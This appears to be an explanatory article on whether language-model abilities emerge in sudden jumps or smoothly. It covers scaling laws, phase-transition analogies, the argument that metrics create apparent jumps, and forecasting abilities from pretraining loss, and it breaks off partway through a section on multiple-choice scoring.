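# Whether abstraction, meta-learning and world models make neural networks improve in jumps or smoothly

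## What would count as a sudden change in how a system learns

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. As developers have made these networks larger and trained them on more text, the average quality of the predictions has improved smoothly, along curves that simple formulas fit well. Particular abilities have improved less evenly. For example, a smaller model may fail at nearly every three-digit addition while a larger one of the same design gets most of them right. Researchers disagree about whether such jumps are real or come from the way people score the models. They also disagree about what causes any real jumps. The larger network may do the same thing better, or it may do something different, such as applying a general rule where the smaller one relied on stored cases.

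### Training, loss and the scaling law

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and gives a probability for every token that might come next. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are numbers that start out random. A large model has billions of them. During training, a program runs the network on a stretch of text, compares its predictions with the tokens that followed, and adjusts every parameter slightly to make the right tokens more probable. Each round of adjustments is a training step, and a long run takes hundreds of thousands of steps. Nobody writes in any grammar, facts or arithmetic. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, stresses in an explainer on emergence that programmers specify how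 the network learns and only find out afterwards what it can do.

Transformers contain components called attention heads. For each token in a text, a head selects which earlier tokens to draw information from. In "Anna lost her keys", a head might link "her" to "Anna". The heads are interchangeable at first. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, describes how they take on distinct jobs during training, sometimes over a short period.

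The usual measure of a whole network's performance is its loss, which is the average of −ln p over the tokens in some held-out text, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The value of −ln p is 0.69 when p is one half, 2.30 when p is one tenth, and 0 when p is 1, so a lower loss is better. The loss is also called log-perplexity.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, put it at roughly six operations per parameter per training token, so a model with a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of text needs about 1.2 × 10^20. A scaling law links compute to loss:

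L(C) = L_min + a·C^(−b)

C is compute. L_min is a floor that no amount of compute gets below, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The constant a sets the scale, and b sets how fast the loss above the floor shrinks. Kaplan and colleagues used a simpler fit with no floor and found b to be about 0.05. On that fit, a model with a loss of 3.0 would reach 2.67 with ten times the compute, 2.38 with a hundred times and 2.12 with a thousand times. Each tenfold increase cuts the loss by the same 11 per cent, and the trend held over eight orders of magnitude of compute. The floor is still unknown, and OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post about the company's progress in pretraining, acknowledges this for its own evaluation data.

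Loss can follow a smooth power law even when the training data contain none. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) describes small two-layer transformers trained on such data, random walks over a random graph of 8,000 nodes. A power law fit their loss better than the best exponential curve did, with a squared error between six and seven times smaller as the models grew and about 24 times smaller as the data grew. A smooth loss curve therefore doesn't show what kind of structure a network has learned, or whether it learned that structure in pieces.

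### Size, steps and dates

Before calling a change sudden, one has to say what was varying. Most of the famous examples concern model size: researchers take several finished models and plot their scores against the number of parameters. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, cite the standard case of three-digit addition, where a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1 per cent, one with 13 billion scored 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion scored 80 per cent. (There is a thirteenfold gap between the last two models. The figures cannot show whether the rise inside that gap was a cliff or a slope.)

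Researchers can also look for sudden changes within a single model by testing checkpoints saved during training. Barez and colleagues recount a well-known example in which a model's ability to benefit from earlier text improves sharply between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. Only models with more than one layer make this change, and they make it early. A plot comparing finished models of different sizes, all with at least two layers, would therefore not show it, because every model on the plot would already have changed.

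The remaining axis is calendar time, with each model plotted at its release date. This is the progress the public sees, and it is the hardest to interpret because developers change many things at once. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, although one of the four measures it examined showed no acceleration. Over the same few months, developers also put more reinforcement learning into training and used more compute on each answer. We can't tell from release dates alone which of these changes caused the acceleration.

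A sudden gain in ability over time may not come from better next-token prediction. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's pretraining loss barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that the large gains in that period came from later stages of training. Some gains require no further training. CSET gives the example of asking a model to "think step by step", which can make it much better at mathematics without changing its weights.

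### Sharp, new or unforeseen

People who call a change sudden can mean different things. They may mean that it is sharp, with most of the change falling within a narrow stretch of the axis on a measure that can take in-between values. They may mean that a different mechanism now produces the behaviour (a regime shift), rather than more of the same process. Or they may mean that nobody extrapolating from smaller or earlier models would have expected the result.

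Definitions of emergence differ, and not all of them require a sudden change. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. CSET points out that this definition mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, though the paper relies on both. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) report in their survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, that most academic work uses Wei's definition. They count unpredictability and the size of the improvement as its two additions to older ideas of emergence. For Krakauer and colleagues, emergence need not be abrupt, but the system must reorganise so that a new, simpler description predicts its behaviour, as when pressure and flow replace the paths of individual molecules.

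A system's performance can jump sharply even if the system has not reorganised and the jump was predictable. When a programmer writes a sorting routine, the share of items that end up in the right place stays low until the last loop is added, then rises to 100 per cent. The programmer knew in advance which line would cause the jump. Krakauer and colleagues use the example of an unfinished program to argue that a jump on completion does not make the result emergent. Nothing in the program has reorganised, and the design was there from the start, although one could argue that the last loop is itself a new mechanism.

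A change of mechanism can be gradual and predictable. Early in training, language models match the frequencies of single tokens and short sequences, and they fit more complex structure later. The basis of their predictions changes without a sudden jump, and the order is regular enough that a researcher can expect it in the next run. Barez and colleagues also describe small transformers that first learn to solve a task from examples in the prompt and later switch to answers stored in the weights, while the training loss keeps falling throughout.

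*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, shows how averaging can produce results that are merely unforeseen. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard. As models grow, the score on the easy half falls from 70 to 60 per cent while the score on the hard half rises from 30 to 40. The overall score stays at 50, and a forecaster who sees only that score predicts stagnation. Then the easy half stops falling and the overall score starts to rise, although each half has changed gradually throughout. A forecaster who saw both halves would have done better, so whether a result is unpredictable depends on who is predicting and from what data.

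OpenAI's post describes a real case that is harder to classify. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on the company's main evaluation set, and GPT-4 had about 0.91. When the company moved to a model at about 0.76, it began to get groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems. OpenAI says it was not clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these levels. This is good evidence that the abilities were hard to predict. On its own, it is no evidence about the mechanism behind them and only weak evidence that they appeared suddenly, because a list of solved problems doesn't show how close earlier models came.

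### The comparison with boiling and magnetism

Much of the vocabulary here comes from physics. A phase transition is an abrupt change in a system's state while some quantity, such as temperature, varies gradually. Physicists track the state with an order parameter, a number that differs between the phases, such as density for water and steam or magnetisation for iron.

In a first-order transition, the order parameter itself jumps. Water at normal pressure turns to steam at 100 °C, and its density falls more than a thousandfold. The free energy can be drawn as the height of a landscape with two valleys, one for each phase, and the system tends to settle in the lower valley. Heating tilts the landscape gradually. The valleys are level at the boiling point, and the steam valley is lower just above it, so the favoured state switches abruptly even though the landscape changes smoothly. Because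 a ridge separates the valleys, a system can linger in the old one. Very clean water, for example, can stay liquid well below 0 °C until a disturbance makes it freeze. Zhao sketches the same picture for a network in training, with one valley for memorised answers and one for a general rule.

A continuous transition has no second valley to jump to. The magnetisation m of iron shrinks steadily as the metal heats and reaches zero at a critical temperature T_c. The physicist Lev Landau captured this with a simplified free energy:

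F(m) = r·(T − T_c)·m² + u·m⁴, with r and u positive

Above T_c the lowest point is at m = 0. Below it, setting the slope to zero gives two lowest points, m = ±√(r(T_c − T)/(2u)). As the temperature falls below T_c, the size of m therefore grows continuously from zero, but infinitely steeply at first. Cooling a hundredth of the way from T_c to a given temperature already produces a tenth of the magnetisation at that temperature.

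Strictly speaking, both kinds of transition exist only in an infinitely large system. In a finite one, the probability of each state is a ratio of finite sums of smooth functions of temperature, so it also varies smoothly. Suppose N particles are either all in phase A or all in phase B, and let d be the free-energy advantage of B per particle, in units of thermal energy. The probability of finding phase B is then 1/(1 + e^(−N·d)). With 10 particles, this probability rises from 10 to 90 per cent as d goes from −0.22 to +0.22. With 1,000 particles, the same rise happens between −0.0022 and +0.0022. Both curves are smooth, but the second is a hundred times steeper.

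Every neural network is finite, so requiring a literal discontinuity would rule out phase transitions by definition. Zhao suggests asking whether the curve steepens towards a sharp limit as the system grows, and how fast the transition narrows. This requires comparing systems of several sizes, because a single steep curve might just be ordinary improvement that is quick.

Krakauer and colleagues doubt that the comparison applies to language models. Temperature is one number, whereas "scale" covers a vast body of interdependent text and billions of interdependent parameters. It is also unclear whether the abilities have distinct phases, or whether a jump in accuracy reflects any reorganisation inside the network. These objections are fair when the term is used loosely for benchmark scores, but they apply less to small experiments where a researcher varies one quantity and inspects the network's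 internals.

### Three candidates for a new mechanism

People often cite abstraction, meta-learning and world models to explain jumps, because each would replace one way of producing answers with another.

An abstraction is an internal representation of a general rule or variable that applies to unseen cases, in place of stored cases. For example, there are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers. A network that only stores their sums will answer half of them correctly once it has stored half. A network that represents column addition with carrying can also add pairs that never occurred in training. Storing more sums does not produce this procedure, so one might expect a sudden change when the procedure takes over. However, stored answers and a general rule can coexist for a long time. In grokking, where a network performs well on unseen cases only long after it has fitted the training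 cases, the rule develops while memorised answers still dominate the output.

Meta-learning means training over many tasks so that the system acquires a procedure for learning new ones. In language models it shows up as in-context learning, in which the model picks up a task from examples in the prompt with no change to its weights. Zhao discusses transformers trained on sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before it. Such a network can learn to estimate the chance that symbol j follows symbol i as

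(times j has followed i so far) / (times i has occurred so far)

with all the counting done inside the current sequence. This works on a source the network has never met, where stored statistics from old sources would be useless. The weights now hold a method of learning as well as its results, and part of the improvement happens while the model reads the prompt.

"World model" is the loosest of these terms, and *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) notes that it has no precise definition. Its modern use goes back to Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018), in which a large network learned a compressed representation of a game environment and a small controller then learned to act using it. The survey *World Models* (2026) defines the term as an internal model that predicts how an environment changes over time and in response to an agent's actions. Such a model only has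 to represent the parts of the environment needed for prediction and control.

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) sets a stricter standard. The network must use the representation to compute its output, and further checks must rule out that the representation follows trivially from the data or the task. The paper's example is a robot vacuum cleaner that uses camera images to work out its position in a floor plan, then chooses motor commands based on that position. If the lighting changes, this robot only has to relearn how to find its position, while a robot that maps images straight to motor commands has to relearn what to do everywhere in the flat. Correcting the plan in one place also improves every route through that place. The floor plan is a different mechanism with different benefits, but a network could still learn it gradually, one room at a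 time.

### The main positions

Some researchers argue that the jumps come from the metric. On this view, all-or-nothing scoring makes steady improvement look like a jump, and the jump disappears when the score gives partial credit.

The opposing camp thinks at least some jumps are real thresholds, where a previously missing mechanism starts to work. Barez and colleagues accept that the choice of metric explains some of the reported jumps, but they cite sharp transitions in continuous measures, in the loss on individual examples and in the internals of individual training runs.

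An intermediate view is that jumps are real for each skill or each run but average into smooth curves. If a network acquires a thousand skills at different moments, and each accounts for a thousandth of the total improvement, the overall curve will look smooth. Conversely, Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which many attention heads each changed gradually but together produced a sharp transition. Total loss should fall smoothly under both the metric view and the averaging view, so it cannot be used to decide between them. Telling them apart requires examining single skills or single runs with a measure that gives partial credit.

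## Benchmark scores across model sizes, and the argument that the metric makes the jump

Most evidence for sudden abilities comes from plots of test scores against size or training compute for a family of models (versions of one design). Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected such plots in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* for OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, and several others. To apply their definition of emergence, they treated an ability as absent while scores stayed near random guessing and as present once scores rose well above it. In most of the tests, the model saw a few worked examples in its prompt and had no further training.

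### Scores that leave chance

On a set of arithmetic problems (three-digit addition and subtraction, two-digit multiplication), GPT-3's scores stayed close to zero until the version with 13 billion parameters, which took about 2 × 10^22 operations to train. LaMDA's scores didn't rise until 68 billion parameters and 10^23 operations. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, versions of GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla trained with about 10^22 operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while versions trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 did much better. Neither GPT-3 nor Chinchilla beat chance at any size on Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, but PaLM did with 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10^24 operations.

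GPT-3's developers attributed its failure on the Word in Context benchmark to its architecture or training objective, and suggested changing them. PaLM succeeded without those changes, using about eight times as much compute as GPT-3. Scores that stay flat as models grow are therefore poor evidence that a design can't do a task.

As with three-digit addition, the models tested on MMLU are too far apart in compute to show how steeply scores rose. The largest version of Gopher was trained with 43 times as much compute as the second largest, and for Chinchilla the ratio was 66. The scale needed to beat chance on a task also varies between model families. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models stayed near chance, although it was smaller and had used less compute than either.

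Those 14 tasks belong to BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks from 450 researchers, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* Srivastava and colleagues, who presented the benchmark in 2022, devised two measures to separate steady improvement from "breakthrough" behaviour. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), a study of how such behaviour varies with the random seed, gives the formulas. Put the scores of a model family in order of size, call the change from each model to the next a step, and let R be the gap between the highest and lowest scores (negative if the lowest comes from the larger model). Then:

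linearity = R / √(mean of the squared steps)

breakthroughness = R / √(median of the squared steps)

Suppose five models score 0, 2, 4, 6 and 50. The median squared step is 4, so breakthroughness is 50/2 = 25. The mean squared step is 487, so linearity is only 2.3. A family of models that scores 0, 12.5, 25, 37.5 and 50 gets 4 on both measures. But if most of the steps are exactly zero, the median is zero too, and breakthroughness is infinite. This can happen just because a test is too coarse to detect the small models' progress.

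Wei and colleagues sorted the BIG-bench tasks by hand instead, and labelled 67 of 210 as emergent. Wei later extended the list in *137 emergent abilities of large language models* with examples from other tests. The total is less impressive than it sounds, because 44 of the entries are MMLU subjects on which Chinchilla rose above chance somewhere between 7 and 70 billion parameters, and all 44 rest on the same two models.

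### How scoring can turn a smooth improvement into a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argue that the researcher's choice of metric can produce these curves by itself. They start from a model family whose loss on each token falls as a power law in the number of parameters N:

loss per token = (N/c)^(−a), with c and a positive

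The probability of the right token is then p = exp(−(N/c)^(−a)), which climbs smoothly towards 1 as the model grows. Now suppose that an answer is L tokens long and the grader accepts it only if every token is right. If the tokens are independent, the chance of success is p^L. A grader who counted wrong tokens instead would find L(1 − p) of them on average. For a ten-token answer, the two ways of grading give very different pictures:

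| p | Loss per token | Tokens right, out of 10 | Chance that all 10 are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5.0 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 8.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 9.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 9.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 9.9 | 0.90 |

As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the model gains three correct tokens, but its exact-match score reaches only 11 per cent. The next 1.9 correct tokens add about 80 points. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that real tokens aren't independent (when adding numbers, one missed carry can make more than one digit wrong), but they find the approximation close enough to reproduce the published curves.

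Multiple-choice tests have a different kind of threshold. BIG-bench's multiple-choice grade is 1 if the model gives the right option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. With two options, raising the right one's probability from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the grade from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which here is the squared gap between 1 and the probability of the right option, only falls from 0.26 to 0.24. The threshold explains a jump on one question, but the average over a whole test jumps only if the model crosses the threshold on many questions at about the same model size.

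Small test sets make the problem worse because a low success rate often shows up as zero. A model with a per-token accuracy of p = 0.5 gets about one ten-token answer in a thousand completely right. On a test with 100 questions, it will score zero about nine times out of ten. The test would need about 3,000 questions to have a 95 per cent chance of recording at least one success. Some BIG-bench tasks are very small. The one on logical arguments has 32 questions, so its score moves in steps of about 3 percentage points.

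*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) estimates very low success rates by asking a model the same question until it passes, up to about 100,000 times, and dividing the number of passes by the number of attempts. Small models that would score zero on an ordinary test had success rates of around one in 100,000, and these rates rose steadily with size. The method doesn't work for multiple choice, where a model that knows nothing still passes often by guessing.

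### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, using four sizes of GPT-3 from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Under exact match, which requires the whole answer to be right, scores on four- and five-digit answers jumped as the models got larger. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, which is the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to reach the right answer. By this measure, performance improved steadily. Testing on more questions showed that even the smallest model's exact-match score was above chance, and that accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^L predicts.

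This is good evidence that the outputs of the smaller models were already improving. It is weaker evidence about what happened between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold gap with no models in it. With only four points, neither a smooth line nor a jagged one can show whether there was a sudden change in that gap.

Wei objects in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that for many tasks only the exact answer is useful. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. Perhaps 37 is closer than −2.591, but it isn't clear how much partial credit it deserves, or why that credit would measure the ability to add.

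Barak (2023), in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, makes a similar point using the example of an athlete training to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump grows steadily, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises abruptly. Barak accepts that many sudden jumps in scores disappear under another metric, but doesn't conclude that all emergent abilities are mirages, because many real tasks require a long series of correct steps. If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a task with 100 steps succeeds 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, it succeeds 90 per cent of the time. People also may not know how to split a task into steps until it has been solved, so they could predict the next model's loss precisely and still not know which new tasks it would complete.

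A user can see a sharp change in what the model is good for without any regime shift, because the model may be doing the same thing as before with fewer mistakes.

### Other metrics and other networks

Part of the argument against BIG-bench's jumps is that few of its metrics show them. Using the breakthroughness formula, Schaeffer and colleagues found possible jumps under at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. In Wei's hand-labelled list, exact string match and multiple-choice grade accounted for more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that if the jumps came from the models, they should also appear under other reasonable metrics.

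The 92 per cent figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-bench results used those two metrics. If nearly all did, nearly all the jumps would appear under them whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues also made a more convincing, direct comparison. They took tasks on which LaMDA's scores jumped under multiple-choice grade and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. They also warn that some striking curves could appear by chance, because at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families give close to 90,000 combinations.

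The researchers then deliberately produced jumps in image networks, where nobody had reported them. One set compressed and reconstructed small photographs, and its average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers counted only images with an error below a fixed cutoff, the score stayed near zero and then rose sharply. Transformers that classified handwritten characters improved steadily in accuracy, but their score jumped when a group of images counted as correct only if every image in it was classified correctly. A network trained on handwritten digits behaved the same way.

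These experiments prove that a metric can create a jump, but not that one did so in any particular language model, and the paper explicitly allows for real emergent abilities. Schaeffer was less cautious in Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

### How fast the loss has to fall

The formula p^L is more demanding than it looks. Combined with the power law, it gives:

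chance of success = exp(−L·(N/c)^(−a))

On a plot with a logarithmic size axis, making the answer longer shifts this curve to the right without changing its steepness, which depends only on a. Going from 10 to 90 per cent success requires the loss per token to shrink 22-fold, however long the answer is. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.05 for ordinary text, that would take about 10^27 times as much compute. So if the metric explanation is right, the loss on the task must be falling much faster than the loss on text in general.

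GPT-3's three-digit addition scores (1, 8 and 80 per cent at 6.7, 13 and 175 billion parameters) can serve as a rough check. Taking −ln of them gives 4.61, 2.53 and 0.22. The two smaller models imply an exponent of about 0.91, and extending the curve to the largest predicts a score of 79 per cent. A straight line on the usual plot would have predicted about 35 per cent. (Because the two smaller scores are rounded, the curve's prediction could be anywhere from 68 to 88 per cent.)

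So the best-known jump, in addition, fits a smooth formula well, though the formula was fitted afterwards, to three points. But the fit doesn't explain why addition improved so much faster than prediction of ordinary text. Each tenfold increase in model size cut the loss on the addition answers by 88 per cent, while a tenfold increase in compute cut the loss on ordinary text by 11 per cent. A mechanism for addition that forms gradually as models grow would fit the curve just as well as a general reduction in errors.

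Hu and colleagues tested the same formula on two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. From the smaller models, they predicted the largest model's success at writing code with a deviation of 0.05 per cent. The formula didn't fit other tasks, where success still rose smoothly but the improvement sped up with size in a way the formula doesn't allow. They call this accelerated emergence.

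They rule out the need for multiple steps as the explanation, and the algebra supports this. If each step of an answer has its own power law, the step that improves most slowly comes to dominate the total loss, so progress on a single question should slow down. They suggest instead that several circuits inside the network compete to produce the answer, and that a better one takes over as the model grows. This would be a regime shift, but the scores alone can't confirm it.

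### Jumps that partial credit does not remove

Some of the evidence in Wei and colleagues' appendix is hard to explain by the metric alone. They measured LaMDA's loss, which doesn't grade answers as all-or-nothing, on six emergent BIG-bench tasks. On all six, the loss improved even among models whose scores were stuck near chance, which supports Schaeffer's argument. But on the three tasks where the model had to write out an answer, the loss also began to fall faster at about the model size where the score began to rise sharply. In a later reply, Wei stresses one of these tasks, transliteration from the International Phonetic Alphabet, where the change is large and hard to predict from the smaller models. Alex Tamkin of Anthropic said in Quanta Magazine that some jumps remain even with continuous metrics and with predictions of a single step.

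Wei and colleagues also found that scores on three written tasks still jumped under BLEU, ROUGE and other metrics that award partial credit. This evidence is weakened by the fact that BLEU and ROUGE can themselves change abruptly. BLEU, for instance, multiplies the match rates for runs of one, two, three and four words, so in its basic form a text with no matching four-word run scores zero. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, both metrics fell steeply after small increases in the error rate.

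The probabilities that models assign to multiple-choice options are more informative. On three tasks, Wei and colleagues found that the log-probabilities of the right and wrong options moved together across the smaller models, then separated at about the size where accuracy rose. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) describes a similar separation on six breakthrough tasks that began when perplexity on held-out text fell below 8 (a loss of about 2.1). The gap between two log-probabilities can take any value, so the grading rule didn't create the separation.

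Some scores fall over several model sizes before they rise, and Wei counts these as especially strong cases. The p^L formula can't produce this dip from steady improvement, because p^L rises whenever p does. If the metric is fixed, the underlying probabilities must have got worse and then better.

Another of Wei's examples is easier to explain without a jump. Writing out their reasoning makes small models worse at some problems and large models much better. Suppose a written solution has five steps. A model that gets each step right 60 per cent of the time gets 8 per cent of its solutions right, and one that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time gets 77 per cent right. If the accuracy of direct answers rises from 10 to 30 per cent over the same range, written reasoning goes from slightly worse than direct answers to far better without any abrupt change.

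### Choosing the metric afterwards

Even when a softer metric gives a smooth curve, someone has to know in advance which metric to use. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, a LessWrong discussion that shares the paper's title, one commenter points out that people chose accuracy before they knew how it would scale, and chose edit distance later to remove jumps that everyone had already seen. Another commenter replies that giving partial credit is an obvious idea, and expects the same metrics to keep producing smooth curves on new models. Checking this on new models would be a fair test of the two views, because the curves might not be smooth.

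Wei describes a successful prediction as one in which a forecaster measures loss and accuracy on small models, extrapolates the loss to a large one, and converts it into an accuracy. In 2023 Wei had seen no substantial evidence that anyone could do this, and thought some behaviours were unpredictable even from models with half the compute. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the abilities remain unpredictable as long as nobody can tell which metrics will show a jump, or when.

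Later work has partly answered them. Hu and colleagues made their code-writing prediction before training the largest model, although they extrapolated from success rates without using the loss. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) reports predicting the point of emergence from models with up to 4.3 times less compute on MMLU and 3.9 times less on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On two other tests, the method could predict only about twofold ahead in compute. Predicting the largest GPT-3 model from the smaller published versions would have required extrapolating further than this method has managed, since the two largest versions differ 14-fold in compute.

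### Capability has no natural unit

Edit distance isn't a neutral measure either, because rescaling the vertical axis can turn any steadily rising curve into a straight line or a sudden jump. In the table of ten-token answers, the error rate per token halves between p = 0.8 and 0.9, and halves again between 0.9 and 0.95. This progress can correctly be described as slowing, because the number of correct tokens rises by 1 and then by 0.5, or as steady, because the exact-match score rises by 24 points and then by 25.

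Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, contrasts capability with temperature. Each extra degree Celsius is the same amount hotter, but no known scale measures capability in equal steps, so a small step in a benchmark score might be a large step in capability, or the reverse. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* uses FrontierMath, a set of 300 mathematics problems, as an example. Suppose a new model scores 20 points higher by solving 60 more problems. It may have become much better at mathematics in general, or the 60 problems may be similar and all need one skill that the previous model lacked. The size of the jump in score therefore depends partly on which problems the benchmark's designers chose.

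Changing the scale while preserving the order of the scores can make a curve look steeper or flatter, but it can't change which model scores higher or whether a dip is followed by a rise. Curves that dip and then rise are therefore better evidence than steep ones. Measures with their own units, such as the time an AI system saves a worker, also avoid part of the problem, but they're harder to collect.

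Sceptics have also objected to the horizontal axis, because most of these plots use a logarithmic scale for model size. Wei replotted GPT-3's arithmetic scores on a linear scale, and the rise between 7 and 13 billion parameters was still there. A logarithmic axis is also reasonable because developers tend to increase model sizes by multiples (PaLM's grow about eightfold each time).

### One training run per size

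Each point on these plots normally comes from a single training run, so the plots don't show how much scores might vary with the random seed. The models in a family also often differ in more than size. LaMDA's 29-billion-parameter version was trained on 132 billion tokens of text, while the 68-billion-parameter version, the first in the family to do well at arithmetic, was trained on 292 billion. The extra data may have contributed as much to the improvement as the extra parameters.

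These curves show the approximate scale at which a particular family of models became able to do something useful, and the scores of smaller models can sometimes reveal progress that a strict grader missed. But the curves can't show how a model gets its answers. GPT-3's 80 per cent on three-digit addition might come from stored sums and partial rules, or from a general procedure that goes wrong one time in five. To tell these apart, a researcher would need test sums that were certainly absent from the training text, or a way to see how the network computes its answers.

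## Predicting abilities from pretraining loss

Developers can forecast a large model's loss from smaller models, often before they start training it. If they also knew which abilities come with a given loss, jumps in ability would no longer surprise them. Such forecasts also test for a regime shift, in which a new mechanism takes over at some scale. If smaller models contain no trace of that mechanism, extrapolating from them should fail, so a successful forecast is evidence against an abrupt change of this kind.

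### Abilities plotted against loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained 31 models from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They trained three of them, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, and tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. The other 28 had between 300 million and 6 billion parameters and were trained on up to 500 billion tokens. The 12 test sets covered six kinds of task, from general knowledge to mathematics word problems, each in both languages.

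When the team plotted scores against loss, models of every size fell on roughly the same curve for each task. A small model trained for a long time did about as well as a large model trained briefly, if their losses matched. When plotted against compute, the same checkpoints formed separate curves on most tasks. This helps explain why abilities appear at different sizes in different model families. Meta's LLaMA, which was trained on more and better-filtered text than GPT-3, scored higher on MMLU with 13 billion parameters than GPT-3 did with 175 billion.

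*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) recounts a similar result for another Meta family, OPT, where perplexity predicted scores on 74 BIG-bench tasks better than size or compute. But the link depends on the training data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites work in which the link held across changes of scale, architecture and even tokeniser (the program that cuts text into tokens), as long as the data stayed the same. Loss is an average over many kinds of text, so two models trained on different mixtures can have the same loss but differ greatly in, for example, programming ability.

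### The threshold at 2.2

Scores on eight of the 12 test sets rose from the start as pretraining loss fell. Scores on MMLU, GSM8K and their Chinese counterparts stayed at the level of random guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then rose gradually.

Du and colleagues checked whether all-or-nothing grading had caused the flat stretch. On MMLU and its Chinese counterpart, they measured the probability that the model gave to the right option, which can take any value from 0 to 1. This probability also stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score improved earlier, but they argue that the early improvement is not real progress. They calculate the score by adding up the squared errors over all four options. A model that always puts its full confidence in option A gets 0 on a quarter of the questions and 2 on the rest, an average of 1.5. A model that always gives each option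 a probability of 25% gets 0.75, which is much better, though neither model has learned anything about the questions.

They use the same reasoning against the 2023 mirage paper, in which jumps on four LaMDA tasks disappeared under the Brier score. If that paper divided the score by the number of options, as they suspect, then only the largest model did better than uniform guessing. The smooth improvement among the smaller models would then reflect decreasing overconfidence rather than growing ability. This argument weakens the most direct evidence for the metric explanation, but it depends on a guess about how the mirage paper calculated the score.

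The evidence for the threshold comes from only three training runs, because all 28 of the smaller runs stayed near chance on the four tests. Pythia, a public model family with saved checkpoints, couldn't confirm the threshold because even its largest model doesn't beat chance on MMLU or GSM8K. The curves bend at the threshold rather than jump, and a smoothly accelerating curve could look much the same. On GSM8K, which requires an exact answer, the p^L effect alone could produce a flat start.

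If the threshold is real, it carries over from loss to size. Take a scaling law with a floor, L(N) = L_min + (N_0/N)^a, where N is the number of parameters, and suppose an ability appears only when the loss is below η. Setting L(N) = η gives the smallest model that has the ability:

N = N_0·(η − L_min)^(−1/a)

The loss follows the same trend through this size, while the score starts to rise above chance. The formula doesn't explain why this happens at η. Du and colleagues suggest that the four tests share a threshold because they are harder than the other eight. They also compare the effect to grokking, since a model could have mastered one pattern, such as addition, while still fitting the text as a whole poorly. They did not look inside the networks to check. The value 2.2 also depends on their text and tokeniser, so it may be a coincidence that it is close to 2.1, the loss at which right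 and wrong options separated in earlier work.

### How wrong options make scores unpredictable

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, looked for the point between loss and score at which predictability breaks down. They tested five model families on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and followed each question through the calculation. The model first gives the right option a probability out of everything it could have written. The program that scores the test then divides this by the total for all the listed options:

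share of right option = p_right / (p_right + sum of p_wrong)

The answer counts as correct if the right option has the largest share. An invented question with two options shows what can go wrong:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right option | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| Probability of the wrong option | 0.0005 | 0.020 |
| Share of the right option | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Grade | 1 | 0 |

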